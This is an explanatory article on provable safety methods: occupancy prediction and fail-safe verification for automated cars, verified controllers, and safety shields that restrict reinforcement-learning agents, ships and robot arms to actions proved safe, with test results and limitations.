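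SPOT also checks whether each road user follows the traffic rules. If a driver speeds, SPOT raises the speed limit used in that driver's prediction to the measured speed plus a margin. If a car enters a forbidden lane, SPOT no longer excludes such lanes from its prediction for that car. The predicted area then grows and leaves the automated car less room, according to CommonRoad's *SPOT*.

SPOT accounts for people and vehicles that the sensors cannot see by adding "phantom" road users at the edges of the visible area, wherever a lane or pavement continues out of sight. A moving phantom vehicle can have any speed from zero to the highest that SPOT allows there. SPOT leaves out phantoms that could not affect the automated car's route. In a simulated intersection where two vehicles and a cyclist blocked the view, SPOT added three moving vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles.

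Koschi and Althoff ran SPOT in a BMW 7 series during four drives on public roads in and near Munich in March 2019. Over 29,818 planning steps, it made predictions for 163,715 detected and 211,863 phantom road users. These totals count each road user again at every step. A two-second prediction for the whole scene took 9.9 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for frequent replanning.

Accuracy is harder to establish. In earlier work, the predictions contained the recorded movements of all 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians tested. On the 2019 drives, however, about 7% of pedestrians exceeded the assumed acceleration limit of 1 m/s², and 31% of cyclists were outside the lanes open to them on the map. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations to measurement errors and incomplete maps. SPOT widened its predictions in these cases only after the violation.

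### Computing the fallback

The fail-safe trajectory must be ready within a fraction of a second, even when there is little free space. Planners that choose from a fixed grid of motions can miss a narrow gap. Pek instead uses convex optimisation, where the cost function and the set of permitted solutions are both convex. In such a problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and standard solvers find it quickly.

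Driving around an obstacle is not a convex problem. The car can pass on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths leads straight into the obstacle. Pek therefore splits the problem in two. The solver first plans the motion along the road, s(t), by minimising

∫ (w_a · a(t)² + w_j · j(t)²) dt, subject to s_min(t) ≤ s(t) ≤ s_max(t)

Here a is the acceleration, j is the jerk (the rate at which the acceleration changes), and the weights w_a and w_j set how much each counts. The limits s_min and s_max keep the car away from every place that others could occupy, and further limits apply to speed, acceleration and jerk. The resulting fallback is safe and as smooth as the limits permit.

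Once the speed is fixed, the solver plans the sideways motion. The equations become linear if the car points roughly along its lane. Three circles cover the car's outline, and each must stay between a left and a right boundary.

A separate calculation determines which side to pass on. It computes the automated car's own reachable set and removes every place where a collision is possible. The remaining area forms one or more corridors, and the solver tries the one with the most space first. If it finds no solution in any corridor, the verifier rejects the plan and the car keeps its previous fallback.

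### Tests on the track and in recorded traffic

For the 2020 study, the team recorded three scenes from a BMW 7 series and later ran the verifier on the recordings. In the first scene, the car waited for a cyclist before turning left ahead of oncoming traffic. In the second, it slowed for a pedestrian who stepped into the road while looking at a phone. In the third, it changed lanes without needing a fallback. The computation took 177 milliseconds on average. Koschi reprints the study with its supplementary results.

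The team repeated the first two scenes with a planner that ignored all other road users. The verifier still prevented every collision, although the car braked at up to 6 m/s² before the left turn. In the pedestrian scene, the average speed was 5% higher than with the normal planner.

Under SPOT's usual rules, a pedestrian walking along the pavement does not cross in front of traffic. The pedestrian scene depended on the authors' decision to lift this rule for the man with the phone before he stepped out. Pek suggests that a separate program could make such decisions, but the guarantee would then depend on that program's ability to spot inattentive people.

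Pek's thesis reports 127 further tests with a BMW 7 series on a fenced track in August 2018. The car drove at up to 15 m/s and braked for or steered around foam dummies. Moving cars and pedestrians were simulated in its computer. The car stayed safe even when the planner produced random trajectories.

To find out how often the verifier would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek analysed the public-road drive with the most rejected plans. A person drove, and the program treated the driver's current steering and pedal input as the plan. In 21 minutes, the verifier rejected 101 of 6,157 plans, or 1.6%. Pek judged 47 rejections justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead or the measurements were too uncertain. The other 54 were unnecessary. Missing right-of-way rules caused 33 of them, solver failures caused 14, and a vehicle that drove off the edge of the map caused 7.

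| Test | Automated car | Other road users | Did the verifier control a real car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced track, 2018 | BMW 7 series | Foam dummies and simulated traffic | Yes |
| Car park, 2018 (Koschi and Althoff) | BMW 5 series at 2 m/s | A pedestrian | Yes |
| Public roads, 2019 | BMW 7 series with a human driver | Real traffic | No |
| Three city scenes, 2020 study | Simulated | Recorded traffic | No |

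None of these tests let the verifier control a car in real traffic, because the authorities had not approved it. The road users in a recording also cannot react to the automated car.

In Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff says the simulations showed no loss of driving performance, despite the common objection that preparing for the worst case makes a car drive too cautiously. The three scenes support his claim, and 1.6% is a low rejection rate. But the verifier ran almost five times a second, which means about five rejections a minute. The longest unnecessary fallback would have slowed the car from 49 to 32 km/h in under two seconds. The driver also had right of way on most of the route. Merging into dense traffic is harder because a driver often relies on others to make room, and Pek says the predictions still need better models of such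 interaction.

Pek also tested comfort in a driving simulator, where 31 people tried an adaptive cruise control with and without the verifier. They felt significantly safer with the verifier in four of five scenes and significantly more comfortable in three. However, the verified version also received information about cars cutting in, which the ordinary version ignored, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the verifier.

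### Controllers that keep a machine close to its plan

A collision-free plan protects nobody if the car does not follow it. On the test track, the BMW strayed up to 2.25 metres from its planned position, in lanes 3.5 metres wide. Schürmann developed controllers that come with a proven limit on such deviations. A typical controller has the form

u(t) = u_ref(t) + K(t) · (x(t) − x_ref(t))

The first term is the command that would follow the plan x_ref if nothing disturbed the machine. The second corrects the command in proportion to the deviation from the plan, and K sets the strength of the correction. Schürmann's optimisation computes the reachable set under a candidate controller and adjusts the controller to make the final set small. The whole reachable set must also avoid unsafe states, and the commands must stay within the limits on steering, braking or motor power.

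This takes too long to do while driving, so most of his algorithms prepare short manoeuvres in advance, such as a brief left turn. One manoeuvre can follow another if the final set of the first fits inside the starting set of the second. A "manoeuvre automaton" stores all the permitted combinations, so the car can link manoeuvres without a new proof.

Anna-Katharina Rettinger, a master's student whom Pek supervised, applied the idea to his fail-safe trajectories. She prepared 16,000 one-second manoeuvres, with disturbance limits taken from the track tests. For a braking fallback, the area the car might occupy stayed clear of the obstacle, but for a fallback that steered around the obstacle, it extended beyond the edge of the road. A guarantee that includes tracking errors therefore needs more space, and some fallbacks that seem safe when those errors are ignored fail the stricter check.

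Schürmann's controllers can also serve as a fallback for an unverified controller. The method works backwards from a safe target to find the set of all states from which the verified controller is certain to reach it. Suppose a car must stop before a line, and a wet road can reduce its braking from 8 to 6 m/s². At speed v, the car is in this set if it is at least v²/12 from the line, which is about 33 metres at 20 m/s. The unverified controller drives the car as long as its next command is certain to keep the car in the set. Otherwise, the verified controller takes over. Safety shields for learned controllers work in a similar way.

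To design such a controller with the AROC toolbox, an engineer supplies a model, the limits and the possible disturbances. AROC then computes the controller and its reachable sets with the help of CORA.

The guarantee applies to the model, and a real robot has friction, delays and sensor noise that the model may not describe correctly. Reachset conformance tests the model against the robot by checking that the model's reachable sets contain all the robot's measured behaviour. If, in the model, a robot's hand stays within 1 centimetre of its path, but measurements show deviations of 1.4 centimetres, the engineer enlarges the disturbance set until the reachable sets contain every measurement, then redesigns the controller for the new model.

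Stefan Liu, Schürmann and Althoff combined the two tasks in a 2023 paper and tested the resulting controllers on a real robot. Their approach answers much of the objection that models are wrong, but only for conditions the measurements cover. A heavier load or a worn joint can cause deviations that nobody has measured.

### Rule-breakers, missed objects and faulty equipment

Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?* reports that the algorithm in the 2020 study works only if human drivers drive legally. Koschi and Althoff reply that a guarantee under stated legal assumptions is better than none, and that SPOT adapts when someone breaks a rule. But it can adapt too late for the car to have a safe way out. If an oncoming driver crosses the centre line 20 metres away and both cars travel at 15 m/s, they meet in less than 0.7 seconds, barely longer than one cycle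 in the 2020 study.

Pek and Koschi had worked on this problem in 2017. Their method finds the stretches of a plan, such as the middle of an overtaking manoeuvre, in which another road user breaking the rules could leave the car without an escape. The planner can then prefer plans that keep these stretches short, which lowers the risk but does not remove it.

The protection against sensor failures is also incomplete. Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area where detection is guaranteed, so their phantom road users cover only areas that the sensors cannot see. They do not account for a pedestrian in plain view whom the software overlooks. SPOT also needs strict limits on measurement errors, but Pek used standard deviations from the software that tracks other road users. A standard deviation describes the typical size of an error, and some errors are larger.

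The verifier's code and the car's hardware can also fail. Pek notes that the strictest automotive safety level permits fewer than one failure in 100 million hours of operation. He proposes duplicate hardware and a formal check of the verifier's code, which is only a few thousand lines long. His prototype had neither, so the proof covers his method but not yet the code and hardware that run it.

### Hidden obstacles after Munich

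At KTH, Pek continued to work on hidden road users. *Foresee the Unseen*, a 2022 paper he wrote with José Manuel Gaspar Sánchez, Truls Nyberg and others, uses a car's earlier observations to narrow down where something could be hiding. If the car's sensors showed an empty side street one second ago and a van now blocks the view, anything behind the van must have entered the street within that second, so it cannot have come far. The method computes where hidden obstacles could have moved, then removes every place that the sensors currently show to be empty. In simulated intersections, the car crossed sooner than with a method that ignored earlier observations, with the same safety guarantee.

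## Restricting a learning agent to actions proved safe

A reinforcement learning agent has to try out actions that may be dangerous, so a fallback planner alone does not settle how it should learn. The Munich students therefore placed a safety shield between the agent and the machine. The shield checks each action and corrects it if the verifier cannot prove it safe.

The idea predates their work. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues built a shield from formulas in temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen and when. Their agent ranks several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. Krasowski and colleagues explain that this works only for problems with few separate states, such as squares on a grid, because the preparation time grows exponentially with the number of states. Reachable sets help with cars, drones and robot arms, which move through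 a continuous range of states.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort provably safe methods into three groups. All of them need a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the verifier can prove action a safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. An action is verified only if every state it can lead to has another verified action, so an agent that starts in a safe state always has a verified action available.

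Suppose a car can accelerate at anything from −4 to 3.5 m/s². The agent outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the program scales to this range, so 0.6 means 2 m/s². Because of traffic ahead, the verifier can prove safety only for accelerations from −4 to 0.5 m/s².

| Method | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action replacement | Use the fallback, here full braking | −4 m/s² |
| Action projection | Use the closest verified action | 0.5 m/s² |
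| Action masking | Rescale the agent's whole output range to the verified range | −0.4 m/s² |

The last value comes from the centre and half-width of the verified range: −1.75 + 2.25 × 0.6 = −0.4. Masking also changes actions that were already safe, so an output that would normally mean −1 m/s² gives −2.2 m/s². The other two methods do not change safe actions. Replacement can also pick a random verified action instead of the fallback, which lets the agent explore more.

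Masking is simpler if the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. The program sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the rest to total 100%. For example, an agent might have a 50% chance of accelerating, a 30% chance of holding its speed and a 20% chance of braking. If accelerating is unverified, the chance of holding speed rises to 60% and the chance of braking to 40%.

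In the 2023 version of their study, Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times. These are the drone results for two common algorithms, PPO and TD3, after training without a penalty for unsafe proposals. Rewards closer to zero are better.

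| Shield | Reward, PPO | Reward, TD3 | Rate of safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.86 | −0.90 | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Replacement, random safe action | −0.39 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Replacement, fallback | −0.27 | −0.26 | 0 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.16 | 0 |

No shielded agent broke the safety limits with any of the five algorithms. Unshielded agents that chose from a fixed list of actions broke them much less often than the two in the table, with violation rates of at most 0.20, but 0.20 is still far too high for a real drone.

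No shield was clearly best by reward, since masking was the worst for PPO and the best for TD3. Replacement did best on average over the five algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable optimisation problem, because small numerical errors sometimes left their own problem without a solution. They also note that two small tasks are not enough to rank the methods in general.

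### Masks that fit the safe actions better

The 2023 form of masking required the verified range to have the same centre as the full range. In the car example, that centre is −0.25 m/s², so the program would have to shrink the verified range to between −1 and 0.5 m/s², and the car could no longer brake hard. With several actions at once, the verified set also had to be a box, which does not suit a drone whose rotors must work together.

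Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended masking to other convex sets in three ways:

- The generator mask describes the verified actions as a zonotope, and the agent chooses the factors that multiply its generators. The calculation that gave −0.4 is the simplest case, with centre −1.75 and one generator, 2.25.
- The ray mask pulls each action towards the centre of the verified set along a straight line, in proportion to the room available in that direction.
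- The distributional mask sets the agent's probabilities outside the verified set to zero and draws an action from what remains.

They tested the masks with PPO. Higher returns (total rewards per run) are better.

| Task | No mask | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal behind an obstacle | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 |
| Steady a drone in three dimensions | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
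| Walk within a power limit | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

Masking helped greatly on the first task, but on the drone it did no better than replacement. The walking result makes the masks look better than they are. A run ended as soon as the robot exceeded the power limit, and over 92% of possible actions did so, so the unmasked agent had little chance to learn. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, ordinary PPO did slightly better than the ray mask.

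The distributional mask was too slow for the walking task. It took about 170 times the computing time of ordinary PPO, compared with 1.6 times for the generator mask and 2.7 times for the ray mask. All three masks require a single convex set of safe actions. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not drive straight on, its safe actions form two separate sets, and the program can use only one of them.

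### How a shield can distort learning

Projection can hide useful information from the agent. In the car example, requests for 1 and 3 m/s² both become 0.5 m/s². The car moves the same way and the agent receives the same reward in both cases, so the agent cannot learn that 1 m/s² was closer to being safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing and examine how its effects depend on where the programmer puts the shield.

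One option is to leave the learning algorithm unchanged and treat the shield as part of the environment, so the agent experiences the corrected action only through its consequences. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward of each action. A perfect critic would give every request above 0.5 m/s² the same value, so the agent could not use those values to decide whether to raise or lower its request. Errors in a real critic's estimates can create enough of a slope for learning to continue.

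The other option is to make the shield the last layer of the agent's network. The algorithm then calculates how a small change in the request would affect the corrected action. For requests above 0.5 m/s², the effect is zero, so the agent gets no direction for improvement, however good the critic is. In a problem with several actions, only the part of the direction that points straight out of the safe set disappears.

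Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable result is the same for the environment version and the policy version. Every training step is also identical for algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and estimate the value of states instead of actions. The choice matters for algorithms such as TD3, which output a single action. In tests with TD3, the environment version was clearly better on three of four tasks, and the policy version was slightly better on the fourth, the pendulum.

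A penalty largely solves the problem. The program subtracts

w × (requested action − corrected action)²

from the reward, where w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 1, a request for 1 m/s² costs 0.25 and a request for 3 m/s² costs 6.25, so the agent can tell them apart. Krasowski and colleagues had already found that even a fixed penalty for each correction improved performance. For the policy version, Markgraf and colleagues trained a second critic to predict future penalties. With this or a simpler correction, the policy version always matched or beat the environment version with TD3, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The environment version with a penalty is therefore a sensible default.

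Masking avoids this problem because, in the car example, each extra 1 m/s² the agent requests still adds 0.6 m/s². *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both projection and the ray mask in a training method that directly calculates how an action affects the reward and passes the result back through the shield.

A shield can also speed up learning because the agent spends no time on actions that end in failure. In the 2023 study, shielded agents started with higher rewards and learned at least as quickly as unshielded ones. The counterargument is that an agent sometimes learns more about a machine by making mistakes with it, which is possible only in simulation.

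### Projection with polynomial zonotopes

To project an action, the program must identify which other actions are safe, and checking them one at a time would be slow. Kochdumper, Krasowski and others avoided this in 2023 by computing one reachable set for a whole range of actions and keeping track of which states each action leads to.

Take a car that drives at 10 m/s and accelerates at a for one second, with a disturbance of up to 0.2 metres. Its position at the end is

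10 + 0.5a + 0.2β, with β between −1 and 1

The worst case is β = 1, so if the car must not pass 10.45 metres, 10 + 0.5a + 0.2 ≤ 10.45, which gives a ≤ 0.5 m/s². The program finds this limit without computing a new reachable set for each acceleration. In a nonlinear system, the position also depends on powers and products of the actions, which a polynomial zonotope can represent. The projection then becomes an optimisation problem with polynomial constraints, in which some variables must be integers. Krasowski and colleagues report that the method worked on two drone tasks, in simulated motorway driving and on a real model racing car.

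Kochdumper now plans to apply safety filters, another name for such shields, to spacecraft controlled by reinforcement learning. Spacecraft suit the approach in one respect, because engineers can model orbital motion far more accurately than they can predict pedestrians' behaviour.

### Traffic rules at sea

Avoiding a collision is a simple specification compared with obeying traffic law. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREGS, tell a ship which way to turn and when to hold its course. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, translated the main rules for two motor vessels into temporal logic. With their time limits filled in and the details simplified, the rule for a ship that must give way to another crossing its path is

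G( crossing → F[0, 130](turn right) and F[60, 200](no collision course) )

G means "at all times", the arrow means "if … then", and F means "at some moment in this interval", with the interval given in seconds. A ship that has to give way must make its turn within 130 seconds, and the two ships must be off their collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds. The turn must be at least 20 degrees so that the other crew can see it.

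A statechart, a diagram of situations and the events that lead from one to another, tracks which rule applies. It has six states: no encounter, hold course, three kinds of giving way, and emergency. If the ship must give way, a search program tries sequences of turns and speed changes and keeps those that satisfy the rule. Masking then restricts the agent to actions from those sequences. If the other ship's reachable set for the next three minutes overlaps the agent's course, the emergency state begins and the agent must follow a fixed emergency controller.

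Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 dangerous encounters in the format of Krasowski's CommonOcean test problems, which specify the ship's starting state, its goal, the navigable area and the other traffic. They trained on 70% of the encounters and tested on the rest. The masked agent always obeyed the formal rules, never collided and usually reached its goal. A second agent, which received rewards for obeying the rules but had no mask, still often broke them and collided after training.

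The agent is proved to obey the rules, but the absence of collisions was observed in tests and not proved. While giving way, the agent assumes that the other ship keeps its course and speed. The emergency controller has no proof either, because COLREGS do not define minimising the risk. The study also assumed perfect measurements of the other ship and no fixed obstacles.

At Berkeley, Krasowski has continued with temporal logic more than with shields. Neither her 2026 maritime work nor her models of biological molecules uses a shield. In the biological work, a formula describes the behaviour researchers expect, such as a concentration rising and later settling, and a program searches for equations that reproduce that behaviour. The formula is useful because biologists often know the general pattern but have few exact measurements.

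### Robots that brake along their path

Thumm's shield protects people who work within reach of a robot arm. It computes everywhere the person's body could soon be, using the measured position, the measurement error, the sensor delay, and limits on human speed and acceleration. It does the same for the arm. If the two regions could overlap before the arm has stopped, the arm carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that was verified as safe, as Pek's car does, but it always brakes along the path it is already following. A hand that is 0.4 metres from the arm's path and can move at 2 m/s could reach it in 0.2 seconds, so the arm may continue only if it can finish the next piece of motion and stop within that time.

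Such a rule would prevent a robot from taking an object out of someone's hand. The shield therefore has a second mode, which allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below an injury limit. For a hand, the limit is 0.265 joules if the hand can move away and 0.014 joules if the arm could trap it. For an arm with an effective mass of 2 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.51 and 0.12 m/s.

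Thumm addressed the preferences in his thesis title in Text2Interaction (2024), a collaboration with Pavone, Althoff and Christopher Agia. It uses a large language model to turn a person's wishes into a task plan, code for the preferred style of motion and settings for the safety controller. Language models from that time are now outdated, but Thumm's later research still uses a learned model for preferences and a separate controller for safety.

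*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, including Thumm, 2025) applied the shield to diffusion policies, which are networks that learn from recorded human demonstrations and turn random noise into a short sequence of movements. They tend to fail in situations unlike the demonstrations, and a shield that pushes the arm aside can create such situations. Braking along the planned path keeps the arm in familiar positions. The network also receives no direct information about speed, so a slow or stationary arm does not produce unfamiliar input.

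The paper reports task success up to 68 percentage points higher than with a control barrier function, a common filter that adjusts each command to keep the robot away from a danger. In simulation, the robot had to lift a block, move a can and fit a square nut onto a peg while a ball moved around the table. Over 100 runs per task, success averaged 72% with path-consistent braking and 4% with the barrier function. Braking achieved its 72% in a mode that allows gentle contact, whereas the barrier function had to avoid all contact. Under the same no-contact rule, braking achieved 69%, which is still 65 points higher.

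Tests on a real arm showed a smaller gap. When a person and the robot sorted blocks on the same table, the robot succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with braking and 43% with the barrier function. Across four combinations of task and network, the arm succeeded 80% of the time with the shield and 79% without it. It broke the safety limits 56% of the time without the shield and never with it. Most of the feeding tests used a printed face instead of a person.

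An arm that brakes along its path will stop in front of a box left in the way and stay there. Römer and colleagues leave planning around such obstacles to future work.

### The need for a model and a written rule

Critics can fairly object that a shield needs a model of the machine, which reinforcement learning was supposed to make unnecessary. If the model doesn't cover the machine's real behaviour, none of these guarantees is possible, and engineers have to rely on penalties or probability estimates.

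The model can be much simpler than the machine, though. In the ship study, the other vessel is a single point that can move at up to 10 m/s and accelerate at up to 0.045 m/s² in any direction. The model is sound as long as the point can do everything a real vessel does, which engineers can test through reachset conformance. The agent can still learn from a detailed simulation or the real machine. A cruder model makes the reachable sets larger and leaves fewer verified actions. In the extreme case, a car's only verified action is to remain stopped at the side of the road.

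COLREGS can require a ship to hold its course for one vessel and turn away for another at the same time, but they contain no rule for resolving the conflict. Krasowski and Althoff therefore limited their study to two vessels. Regulators would have to specify a resolution before a shield could enforce it.
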